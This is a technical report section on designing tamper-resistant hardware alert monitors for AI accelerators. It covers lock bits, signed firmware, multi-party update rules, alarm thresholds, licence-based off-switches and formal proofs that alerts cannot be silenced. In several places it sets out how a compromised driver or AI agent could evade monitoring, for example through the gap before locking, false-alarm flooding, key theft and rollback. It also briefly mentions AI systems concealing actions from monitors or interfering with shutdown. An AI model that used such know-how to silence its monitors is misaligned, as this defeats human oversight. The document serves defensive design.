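Permanent wiring builds a setting into the circuit. A one-time fuse is a link or memory cell that the chip can change once and never restore. A lock bit freezes an ordinary register until the next reset. Signed firmware can change settings while the chip runs, but the chip accepts only firmware signed by the holder of a secret key. Any software that can reach an unprotected register can change its value at any time.

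| Setting stored in | Who can silence an alert | How to repair a design mistake | What an inspector must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent wiring | The manufacturer before sale; afterwards, only someone who can alter the silicon | Make a new version of the chip | The design, once, and that the chips match it |
| One-time fuses | Anyone who can blow the fuses | Blow a spare fuse, if there is one | The design, and the fuses on every chip |
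| Register locked until reset | Software that runs between a reset and the lock | Change the start-up firmware and restart | The start-up firmware, and the locks after every reset |
| Signed firmware | Holders of the signing key, or anyone who exploits a flaw in the firmware | Send out a signed update | Every version, and which version each chip runs |
| Unprotected register | Any software that can write to it | Write a new value | The value, continuously |

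A blown fuse cannot be restored. If blowing it turns an alert on, someone who later gains access to the fuses can only add alerts, but if blowing it turns an alert off, that person can disable the alert for the life of the chip.

Signed firmware also needs the rollback protection that Petrie and Aarne describe, in which the chip compares the firmware's version number with one in secure memory and refuses older versions. Without it, an intruder could reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne also warn that disturbing the power supply can make a chip accept an invalid signature if it has no defence against this, so signed firmware is weaker against an owner with physical access than against a compromised driver.

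### Configuring OpenTitan's alerts

OpenTitan's alert handler relies mainly on lock bits. Its alerts all start disabled, which prevents false alerts while the chip powers up. OpenTitan instructs privileged firmware to set them up early in the start-up process:

1. Enable each alert, unless it is known to be faulty.
2. Assign it to one of the four classes.
3. Lock these two choices, if desired.
4. Decide when each class escalates and how, and lock those choices too, if desired.
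5. Start the ping timer and lock it.

The firmware has to do the same for the alerts the handler raises about its own wiring. If the alert for failed pings stays disabled, the handler keeps testing its lines, but a failed test has no effect.

Locking an alert is optional, but the handler pings only alerts that are both enabled and locked. Otherwise a ping might fail merely because software had just turned the alert off. Software can still disable an unlocked alert, and because the handler doesn't ping it, a broken wire would go unnoticed. On an accelerator, the lock should be compulsory for any alert that matters.

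OpenTitan's list of registers also marks the important settings as "shadowed", which means that the chip keeps two copies. To change such a setting, software has to write the new value twice, and the hardware accepts the change only if the two writes match. The hardware stores the second copy inverted, with every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, and keeps comparing the two copies. If a disturbance flips a bit in either copy, the handler can raise an alert.

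Shadow registers protect against disturbances and stray writes. They don't stop a hostile program that has permission to write, because it can write twice, so the lock bit has to stop it. The lock bits are not marked as shadowed. Flipping one would make a setting writable again but wouldn't change it, and an attacker would still need software on the chip to do that.

### The gap before locking

After a reset, a disabled alert has no effect until the firmware enables it during set-up. The sender keeps repeating the alert while its cause persists, so the alert still gets through once it is enabled. An event that begins and ends before then is missed.

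Setting up the alerts need not take long. Each of the 65 alerts in the register list needs two writes for its enable bit, two for its class and one for its lock, for a total of 325 writes. If each write takes 10 cycles, that is about 33 microseconds at 100 MHz. The gap before set-up finishes is longer if the firmware does slower work first, such as checking signatures.

The length of the gap matters less than what can run during it. On a security chip, normally only the start-up firmware can run then, but an accelerator's driver may be able to load work early, or to reopen the gap at any time by resetting the chip. A fixed circuit could hold the compute units in reset until every required lock is on. The monitor should also have its own reset, so that restarting the accelerator leaves the monitor's settings locked. A fixed timer could raise an alert if the firmware hasn't finished locking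 in time, a failure that OpenTitan's escalation receivers would not detect.

### What the locks save an inspector

Each alert has one enable bit and two bits for its class, so it has eight possible settings. With 64 alerts, the firmware can choose among

8⁶⁴ = 2¹⁹² ≈ 6 × 10⁵⁷

combinations. The 65th alert makes the number eight times larger. Once the firmware has locked every alert, only one combination is possible until the next reset.

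Locking saves less work than these numbers suggest. If each alert's settings affected only that alert, an inspector could check eight settings for each of 64 alerts in 512 tests. Alerts in the same class share a counter and a response, so more tests are needed, but nobody would have to try 2¹⁹² combinations.

A lock shows only that a setting can't change. The firmware may have locked an alert in the disabled state, so the inspector needs to see the locked values, for instance in an attestation report. Checking the enable bits alone isn't enough, because other settings can have much the same effect as disabling the alert. According to OpenTitan, switching off all four escalation signals in a class is equivalent to switching off escalation for the whole class. With a time limit of zero, software can leave an interrupt unanswered forever. The inspector should trace each alert to confirm that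 it leads to a response.

OpenTitan's firmware can either ban software from clearing a class's alert count completely or ban it only once an escalation begins. Under the second option, an escalation can't be stopped once it begins, and OpenTitan assumes that it will end in a chip reset. This option is more practical for an accelerator, because software can clear a few harmless alerts spread over several months before they add up to a reset. However, a compromised program could also keep clearing the count before it reached the threshold, which only the complete ban prevents.

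### Flexibility against assurance

Faulty sensors are the most ordinary reason to keep a monitor adjustable. If one accelerator in 1,000 develops a detector that is stuck on, a cluster of 10,000 will have about ten that raise the alarm constantly. If nobody can change the response, the owner has to replace all ten. Some working detectors are also noisier in a data centre than in the laboratory, and the manufacturer can't predict this for every customer.

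Threats also change. Researchers first showed in 2014 that certain access patterns could flip bits in ordinary memory chips, so nobody designing a detector before then would have known to look for them. NVIDIA could restrict access to its leaky performance counters by changing its drivers. If the chips had fixed those permissions in their wiring, customers would have had to wait for new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware takes roughly four to eight years to displace older accelerators at the frontier, so a mistake in permanent wiring could last about that long.

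Repairing a monitor after manufacture requires someone with the power to change it. Others can steal or misuse that power, and a government could order whoever holds it to use it. A stolen signing key may work on every chip of the same type, whereas an attacker who has to alter silicon must do it chip by chip. Updates also make inspection harder to finish. If a manufacturer updates the monitor's firmware every month for five years, inspectors have 60 versions to check, any of which may contain a new flaw. Petrie and Aarne add that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a processor built for the purpose.

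The two cases conflict less than they appear to. A new threat can be handled by adding a detector, and a noisy alert by changing how the recipient responds to it. Neither requires the power to silence an existing alert at its source. A broken sensor comes closest to requiring that power, but even then the recipient can often ignore the sensor.

### A permanent core with an adjustable layer

A designer can use this difference by wiring a few alerts permanently and adding a layer of adjustable ones. The two parts combine as

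alert = core OR layer.

The final alert is the core's alert OR the layer's, so the layer can't suppress an alert from the core. Most existing designs instead use "alert = detector AND enable bit", where a single 0 silences the detector. With OR, an inspector can know that a core alert gets out without checking any of the layer's settings, even if there are 2¹⁹² of them.

The core would carry the alerts for uncorrectable memory errors, changed mask settings and missed status messages. It should also include the recording switch and the signal for critical errors, both of which RERI lets designers make unchangeable. The table compares the design with the two extremes.

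| Situation | Everything fixed | Everything adjustable | Fixed core, adjustable layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A core sensor is stuck on | False alerts until someone replaces the chip | Software turns the sensor off | False alerts continue, but the recipient can discount them |
| A new kind of attack appears | No alert until new chips arrive | An update can add a detector, if the chip already measures the right signals | Same as the adjustable design |
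| A compromised driver tries to silence a core alert | It fails | It succeeds, unless a lock prevents it | It fails |
| Someone steals the update key | There are no updates to forge | They can silence every alert | They can remove added alerts or create false ones, but core alerts still get out |

The design does well in all four situations, but the OR gate protects only the step where the alerts combine. An intruder who controls the layer could create thousands of false alerts to hide a core alert, so core alerts need their own queue and counter. The layer should also be unable to reset the chip, because a reset can destroy evidence. The gate also does not help if software in the layer can stop the core's clock or fill the only link to the monitor.

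OpenTitan's alerts start disabled until firmware enables them, but a core alert can't work this way because the firmware might never enable it. Instead, a small fixed circuit could suppress the alert at start-up for a set number of cycles while the power and clocks settle.

The stuck sensor remains the hardest case if the core also triggers an automatic response, because the response happens before anyone can discount the alert. One remedy is a fuse that, when blown, reduces a core alert on a single chip from "report and respond" to "report only". Blowing it could require permission from several parties. This makes the core slightly less permanent, but the alert still reaches the monitor, and the blown fuse shows that someone weakened the response.

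### FlexHEG's rules for updates

Petrie and Aarne would allow far more changes in FlexHEG, because the limits that developers or countries agree on are likely to change along with AI. The Guarantee Processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it. Different types of update could require different approvers or other conditions. An update could also change the rules for accepting later updates.

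Suppose five parties hold keys for approving updates, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each key. With a single approver, the chance of a forged update is 5 per cent. If any three of the five must approve, the chance falls to about 0.12 per cent. Requiring all five would make forgery almost impossible but repairs unreliable. If each party is unavailable or unwilling 10 per cent of the time, an urgent repair would fail 41 per cent of the time under a five-of-five rule, compared with 0.9 per cent under a three-of-five rule.

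These figures assume the parties fail independently. They would be far too optimistic if all five kept their keys in the same product, or if one government could give orders to three of them. For the same reason, none of the keys should be on a machine that the monitored AI system can administer.

Since updates can change the approval rules, the parties could also use one to give up a power for good. They might begin with the right to change any alert, then surrender the right to remove alerts for memory errors once those have worked well for a year. If P₀ is the original set of permitted changes, later sets could only shrink:

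P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

The chip has to store the restriction irreversibly, for example in a fuse, and enforce it with a circuit that updates can't alter. If the restriction were only in firmware, the same parties could approve new firmware that removed it. Rollback protection also has to reject older firmware that would ignore the restriction.

Irreversible updates let a chip start flexible and become more fixed as people gain confidence in it. They also make mistakes permanent, so the parties could first test a restriction with a lock bit, which a reset undoes, and blow the fuse only if nothing goes wrong.

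Restricting who may approve changes is riskier than restricting which changes they may approve. Suppose a change needs approval from three of five parties. If one party is removed and three approvals are still required, two refusals could block a repair instead of three, although the number of groups that could approve a change also falls from ten to four. An attacker who gained control of the approval process even once could remove the parties most likely to undo the damage.

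### Is such a monitor a back door?

Anyone who can update a chip against its owner's wishes has some control over it. Critics call this control a back door, or a kill switch if it can disable the chip. The dispute became public in 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reported that the company denied it and that its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement.

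NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the company's GPUs do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. It says a hardware kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and contrasts it with diagnostic and monitoring software that customers choose to use.

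Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The best known, published by the cryptographer Matt Blaze in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This was possible because the field that gave the government access was protected by a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Clipper shows the risks of secret access, and also of monitors that the people being monitored can bypass and nobody can repair afterwards.

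NVIDIA's objection is strong against a monitor that accepts outside instructions, such as updates through FlexHEG's update process or a remote command to stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne accept part of the objection. Their design goals rule out hidden surveillance, hidden control and deliberate security flaws, and they want the system to be open source so that third parties can check it. They need only the enclosure that reveals tampering to provide evidence about past work. Guarantees about future work require the version that disables the accelerator, which is still an off-switch even if its design is public.

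The objection is much weaker against a fixed core that only sends alerts. The core accepts no commands, and its reports reveal almost nothing about a customer's work. If its design is public, it isn't secret either. NVIDIA would object that the owner can't switch it off, but if the owner could, so could a compromised AI agent with the owner's administrator account.

Signed firmware already gives manufacturers some of the power that NVIDIA warns about. Whoever holds the signing key can approve code that changes how a chip behaves, although someone still has to install it. Requiring several approvals would reduce this concentration of power.

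### The Chip Security Act

US legislators have been debating a related question, though their aim is to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method to check that the chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

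By 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not yet passed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version included the Act and two other export-control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

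Supporters of the bill reject the comparison with a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not stop a manufacturer from choosing to add a kill switch.

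The bill leaves most of the choice between fixed and adjustable mechanisms to the government. The version that the committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections. The Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible when the bill became law. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable, so the owner could move evidence before the inspectors arrived; OpenTitan randomises its pings to avoid the same predictability.

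Even the industry disagrees about whether the tracking requirements are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

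NVIDIA has since moved towards compulsory tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The 2025 statement described acceptable monitoring as something that customers choose, which the tool no longer is for those companies.

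A one-year deadline favours adjustable mechanisms, because new hardware would probably take longer than that to reach all the leading accelerators. The first mechanisms under the Act are therefore likely to be inspections, software or firmware. None of these would protect an error alert from a compromised driver unless designed to. But a chip that can sign a message about its location could sign an alert with the same key, so work done to meet the Act might make protected alerts easier to add later.

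## Setting alarm thresholds and responses

Even when an alert can't be silenced, someone has to decide how much evidence justifies a response. An alarm is an alert, or a combination of alerts, that meets this threshold and triggers a response. If the threshold is too high, real events go unanswered, but if it is too low, operators get more alarms than they can check and automatic responses interrupt legitimate work. A sensible threshold depends on how often the hardware fails without interference.

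### How often large clusters fail

Three reports from 2026 give detailed figures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues) describes a recurring training job at Meta. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* covers the training of a 501-billion-parameter language model. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* covers a smaller cluster of NVIDIA B200s.

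| Cluster | Period | Events | Events per 1,000 GPUs a day | Leading causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | About 10 weeks, calculated from the rate | 678 interruptions | 0.29 | GPU memory (23%), devices on the PCIe link (18%) |
| Reflection AI, 6,144 GPUs | 20.2 days | 103 recoveries | 0.83 | Include power faults, network cards and links between GPUs |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 55 days | 17 failures | 0.61 | Links between GPUs (29%), GPU memory (12%) |

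*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which gives a rate of 0.47, assuming eight GPUs per server. This rate is only roughly comparable to Lablup's, because Lablup also counted events such as slow performance.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have between 29 and 83 interruptions a day at the rates in the table. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, which is nearly three times the rate their own 32,000-GPU job implies. Even very reliable parts fail often when a cluster has so many of them. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour.

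To set an alert threshold for an event, a designer needs to know how often that event occurs. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's 608 H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in 146 days, or one per GPU every ten years. Its A100s had one per GPU about every 32 years. At the H100 rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 27 errors a day, but this estimate is based on only 24 errors, so the true figure could be a third lower or 50% higher.

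Many incidents in AI training have nothing to do with broken hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs. GPU memory errors made up 0.3 per cent, while engineers deliberately restarted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. An alarm set to go off whenever a job stopped would have gone off for each of those restarts.

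Failures also concentrate on a few machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. At Meta, 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers came from seven servers. On Delta, a single memory error on one GPU persisted for 17 days and produced more than a million log entries. An average false-alarm rate can therefore hide a few chips that raise alarms constantly, and replacing those chips may do more good than raising the threshold for every chip.

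### One false alarm per chip per year

Suppose each chip in a cluster of 100,000 raises one false alarm a year. That is a low rate for a single chip, but the cluster would have

100,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 274 false alarms a day.

If each alert took 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take 68 person-hours a day. Reflection AI kept two people on call at a time, which provides 48 person-hours a day if they do nothing else.

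Halting the training job for every alarm would be worse, because the job would make almost no progress. The alarms would come about every five minutes, and Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job across 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes.

Requiring two detectors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, provided the detectors are independent. Suppose each chip has two, each with one false alarm a year, and the monitor raises an alarm only if both fire within an hour of each other. A year has 8,760 hours. When the first detector gives a false alarm, there is a 1 in 8,760 chance that the second will do so in the next hour, and the same chance that it did so in the previous hour. The cluster therefore has

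100,000 × 2 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 23 false alarms a year.

Pairing detectors helps most with rare events. If someone tampers with one chip a year, an operator with single detectors would have to find that case among 100,000 false alarms. With paired detectors, the operator would get about 24 alarms a year, one of them real, and a small team could investigate them all thoroughly.

### Shared causes and missed events

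The figure of 23 holds only if the two detectors' false alarms are unrelated. A dip in the supply voltage, a hot room or a faulty firmware update can set off both detectors. If only 1 per cent of each detector's false alarms come from such shared causes, the cluster has another 1,000 paired false alarms a year, more than forty times the number expected by chance.

A shared cause can also affect thousands of chips at once. Reflection AI had several power events that each made its entire fleet unusable. With a detector pair on every chip, one such event could produce thousands of alarms in a minute. Wan and colleagues find simultaneous failures of several machines extremely rare, so they treat failures as independent when deciding how many spares to keep. Their finding may apply to worn-out parts but not to power events.

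Designers can reduce the problem by choosing detectors that measure different things and have separate clocks and power supplies. The monitor can also treat simultaneous alarms from one power feed as a single incident. It should still check the settings of every affected chip before the chip returns to work, because an intruder might use the confusion to hide tampering.

Requiring agreement also makes the monitor miss more real events. If each detector independently catches 90 per cent of them, both catch only 81 per cent, whereas at least one catches 99 per cent. The monitor would miss a slow fault that set off the second detector two hours after the first. Some events, such as a changed mask setting, may have only one detector. Worst of all, an intruder can prevent the alarm by silencing either detector.

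The monitor should record and send every alert, and require agreement between detectors only before the most disruptive automatic responses. It can also check an alert itself instead of waiting for a second detector. If a circuit detects a changed mask setting, the monitor can read the setting again by another route, which takes milliseconds and gives much better evidence than an unrelated alert within the hour.

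### Five responses

Cluster operators already match responses to the type of fault. Lablup restarts the job after a contained memory error, resets the GPU after a link error, and reboots the server if a GPU has dropped off the bus. ByteDance's system removes a server immediately if a GPU is unavailable. It removes a server for a network fault only after repeated alerts, typically two within five minutes, because many network faults clear up by themselves.

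A safety monitor needs a similar scale, with the strongest responses reserved for events that are severe, well supported by evidence, or both.

| Response | Suitable event | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Corrected memory error | A little storage |
| Notify a person | Repeated corrected errors on one chip | Minutes of someone's attention |
| Limit speed or network access | Changed mask setting that nobody has explained | One server's work, if a spare can replace it |
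| Halt the job | Signs of tampering on several servers, confirmed by a second route | Up to an hour of the whole cluster's work |
| Cut the power | Overheating, or a chip that keeps computing after an order to halt | The same, plus any records that need power to survive |

Most large training jobs run only as fast as their slowest machine, so limiting one server to a tenth of its speed could slow thousands of others almost as much. Cutting off that server's network access and bringing in a spare is usually less disruptive. Speed limits make more sense for a service that answers users' requests, where other servers can take over the work.

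A mistaken halt wastes computing time even after the job resumes. During Beam's training, the job took a median of 9.7 minutes to resume after a failure, then another 50 minutes to reach 95 per cent of its normal speed. Reflection AI estimated the typical loss at roughly an hour, or up to about 6,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is up to about $18,000.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a mistaken halt, and L the loss that a justified halt would prevent. Halting is worthwhile on average if

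p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L).

If C is $18,000 and L is $2 million, the job should halt when there is more than a 0.9 per cent chance that the alarm is real. The paired detectors meet that standard for tampering, because about 4 per cent of their alarms (one in 24) are real, but a single detector doesn't. If the halt would only prevent another $18,000 restart, the alarm has to be more likely real than false. The formula's weakness is that L is mostly guesswork for a security breach, though it is fairly easy to estimate for a corrupted training run.

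Better recovery lowers C, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Salpekar and colleagues split a training job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that a failed group can restart while the others continue. At about 100,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. Engineers built the system to save computing time, and it would also greatly reduce the time lost to a cautious monitor's interruptions.

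Legislators have proposed a similar scale for AI services. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider graduated measures, from slowing a system or restricting one of its capabilities to suspending it and shutting it down. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, argued that the government had "no graduated options" in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. The bill's list of incidents includes an AI system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism or interfering with a lawful shutdown, but the bill doesn't cover alerts from chips.

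### Clearing an alarm

Acknowledging an alarm and clearing it should be separate permissions. Whoever is on call can acknowledge an alarm, which stops the reminders and shows that someone is working on it. Clearing it returns the hardware to service, so whoever clears it needs evidence that the cause is gone.

After an ordinary fault, a test can show that a server is ready to return. Reflection AI tests a repaired server's processors and connections for 2 to 2.5 hours before the server rejoins the cluster, and uses a two-strike rule for each health check to identify servers that fail repeatedly. But hardware that passes a stress test may still have a masked alert. After a security alarm, the server should also have to produce a fresh attestation report showing approved settings, and two people should sign off on its return. Neither person should use an account that the monitored AI system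 controls, for the same reasons that apply to authority over settings. Clearing an alarm should never delete its record.

A monitor needs a schedule of further steps for when nobody answers an alarm. *GPUAlert* (2026) describes jobs that crash early in a twelve-hour reservation and go unnoticed for the rest of it because their owners assume they are still running. An unanswered safety alarm could do much more harm. OpenTitan's escalation takes milliseconds because it waits only for software, but people need minutes to respond. A monitor might call a second person after ten minutes, cut off the server's network access after twenty, and halt the job after an hour if there are signs that the problem has spread.

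The schedule has to specify what happens if operators don't respond to an alert. An intruder who blocks their messages can prevent a response if the default is to do nothing, or cause a shutdown if the default is to shut down. The better default depends on whether a needless response or a missed one would do more harm. Isolating one server by mistake does little harm, so a changed mask setting should trigger isolation automatically. For a few corrected memory errors, the monitor can keep logging.

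Similarly, under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The order would stay in force during the review, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not decide within five days.

### False alarms on purpose

Anyone who can trigger a response can use it to disrupt the cluster. An attacker forcing one halt an hour would have kept Beam's training from settling at full speed. Even without an attacker, 19 of its restarts were followed by another crash before the job had recovered its speed.

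Removing individual servers is safer than halting the job, but spares can run out. ByteDance's system keeps enough spares to cover failures on 99 per cent of days, assuming that servers fail independently. For 1,200 servers with Meta's failure rate, that means about seven spares. False alarms on eight servers in one day would exceed that supply. ByteDance also removes whole groups of suspect machines when it can't quickly identify the faulty ones. In one case it removed six machines, two of which were defective. This saves time during real failures, but a single false alarm could remove several healthy machines.

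The main defence is to limit what each source can trigger. Software on a server should at most be able to cause an alarm about that server, and the automatic response should affect only that server. Halting the whole job should require evidence from several servers or from a detector that their software can't influence. Attackers could still stop the machines they control, but not everyone else's.

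False alarms can also wear down the people who receive them. If operators have time to investigate 50 of 274 daily alarms, chosen at random, they have an 18 per cent chance of investigating any given real one. Another 1,000 false alarms a day reduce that chance to 4 per cent. Operators may also respond by raising the threshold or muting the noisy detector, which might be what the attacker wanted.

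Honest operators can have good reasons to change thresholds. Reflection AI adjusted its alert thresholds, checkpoints and hardware checks during Beam's training. After these and other fixes, the share of time spent on useful training rose from 73 to 92 per cent. There is no sign that the changes hid a real problem. But anyone who can raise a threshold without limit can mask the events it is meant to detect, so the designer should set a maximum that operators can't exceed.

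A monitor should group repeated alerts rather than mute them. Cui and colleagues counted identical errors from the same GPU as one if they came within five seconds of each other. A monitor could do the same while keeping the total count, and treat a sudden rise in that count as a separate event. If a server still produces too many alarms, operators should take it out of service rather than mute it, because muting would let an intruder use the server unwatched.

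Operators can measure alarm fatigue by mixing test alarms in with real ones and tracking the share that staff handle correctly. If that share falls from 95 per cent in January to 60 per cent in June, the threshold is probably too low or the team too small. Salpekar and colleagues tested their diagnostic software in a similar way, by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time.

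### The embedded off-switch

Every response so far starts with an alarm. With Petrie's embedded off-switch, the chip stops unless the thousands of security blocks spread across it keep receiving signed licences. Each block follows the same cycle:

1. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to an outside authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves further use, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
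3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring.
4. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations fail.

Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected or in an unknown place.

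The signature circuit alone takes about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for each block. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this budget tight once designers add protection against power disturbances and timing leaks. But even if each block needed five times Petrie's allowance, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5 per cent of an H100's transistors.

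Communication could be a bigger problem. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences. That is enough for 640 blocks, but 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Encrypted data looks random, so stolen data could pass for these numbers. If 100,000 chips each sent 160 kilobytes twice a day, someone could smuggle out a 140-gigabyte model in less than five days. To prevent this, the numbers would have to use a route that the chip's software cannot write to, but Petrie suggests that an ordinary control processor on the chip could collect them.

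The off-switch also creates new ways to stop legitimate work. Losing every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends backups in several places. A network failure would stop the chips once their allowances ran out. Allowances start at zero whenever a chip powers on, so after a power cut, 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion licences before they could all work again. An authoriser that signed a million a second would take about 17 minutes.

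Licences that last for days give operators time to repair a broken connection, but they also make the off-switch, the strictest response, one of the slowest. With three-day licences, a chip could run for up to three days after the authoriser decided to refuse another licence, or longer if it ran slowly, because each licence limits the number of operations rather than the time.

Nobody has put these blocks into an accelerator. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Chip designers would have to fit thousands of blocks into circuits with tight timing limits, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work on every chip with the same design. Outsiders would also need to inspect the design, manufacturing and key handling before they could trust the result. Ansari also objects that many countries would refuse to let a single party hold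 the power to disable their chips remotely.

A less drastic version would slow the chip when its licence expired. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A month of training would then take more than eight years, but the chip could still run diagnostics and save its work.

When an alarm goes off in a data centre, cutting the server's network or power is faster than waiting for a licence to expire, and easier to undo. The licence-based off-switch is more useful when nobody can cut the network or power, because someone has stolen the chip or its owner refuses to stop. An alarm alone should not cause the authoriser to withhold licences, since one false alarm could then shut down every chip that depends on that authoriser.

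## Testing whether the monitor can be silenced

A well-chosen threshold is useless if the alert never arrives. Chip makers can easily show that alerts arrive when nobody interferes, by causing a few errors and checking that the monitor receives them. Showing that nobody can stop an alert is much harder, because this must hold for everything the monitored computation might do, including things no tester has thought of.

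### A property small enough to check by hand

The non-silencing property is a precise version of this claim. Whatever the monitored computation writes through its permitted interfaces, a raised alert reaches the monitor within N clock cycles. In symbols, for every sequence of writes and every cycle t,

raised(t) ⇒ received(t + d) for some d between 0 and N.

The permitted interfaces depend on the actor. Model code may have access only to a command queue, whereas a compromised driver may also have access to registers, power settings and resets. Without the limit N, an alert could arrive years late and still pass. The property covers only what happens after the detector raises an alert, so the detector needs a separate test.

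Suppose an alert has three bits, called enabled, locked and pending. When the detector finds an event, it sets pending to 1. In the next cycle, the circuit delivers the alert if enabled is 1, and otherwise the alert waits. Software can make one write per cycle. It can change enabled while locked is 0, and it can set locked to 1 but not back to 0. It can't write to pending.

| Enabled | Locked | What software can still change | Does every alert arrive in the next cycle? |
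|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both bits | No, alerts wait until software enables them |
| 1 | 0 | Both bits | No, software can disable the alert just before delivery |
| 0 | 1 | Neither | No, the alert stays off until a reset |
| 1 | 1 | Neither | Yes |

In the second row, software might set `enabled` to 0 in the same cycle as the event. Software can then delay the alert for as long as it keeps the bit at 0, so the property fails no matter how large N is.

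The last row takes 20 checks to prove. Software has five choices in each cycle (write 0 or 1 to either bit, or do nothing), an event may or may not occur, and pending may start at 0 or 1. In all 20 cases, enabled and locked are still 1 afterwards, so the next cycle starts from a state already checked. The proof therefore holds for any number of cycles until a reset.

### Formal proof

A real alert handler has too many states to check this way. The enable, lock and class bits of OpenTitan's 65 alerts alone have 2²⁶⁰ combinations. A model checker is a program that does the same kind of proof on the circuit's source code, using logic to handle huge numbers of states at once. If the property fails, the checker usually produces a sequence of inputs that violates it, which shows engineers what to repair.

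A proof can be weaker than it looks. Some proofs cover only the first few hundred cycles after a reset, which is too few for a ping timer that can wait 65,000 cycles. Engineers also have to give the tool assumptions about the inputs, and an assumption such as "software never disables an alert" would exclude the case the proof needs to cover. If the assumptions accidentally prevent any alert from being raised, the property holds trivially. A good proof therefore comes with a second result showing that alerts can occur in the model.

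### Information-flow analysis

Information-flow analysis checks whether an untrusted signal can influence a protected one. The tool labels each untrusted input and follows the labels through the circuit. For a gate that computes a AND b, with a′ and b′ set to 1 if the inputs carry a label, the output's label is

(a′ AND b) OR (b′ AND a) OR (a′ AND b′).

In the toy alert, a write takes effect if "request AND unlocked" is 1. The request comes from software, so it carries a label. If trusted firmware has locked the alert, "unlocked" is 0 and has no label, so the formula gives 0. The label stops at the AND gate because no request can change the gate's output. Before locking, the formula gives 1 and the label reaches the enable bit.

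This method is good at finding routes that nobody thought to write a property about, such as a power-saving register that affects an alert's clock. But an alert that firmware has locked in the disabled state passes the analysis even though it violates the non-silencing property.

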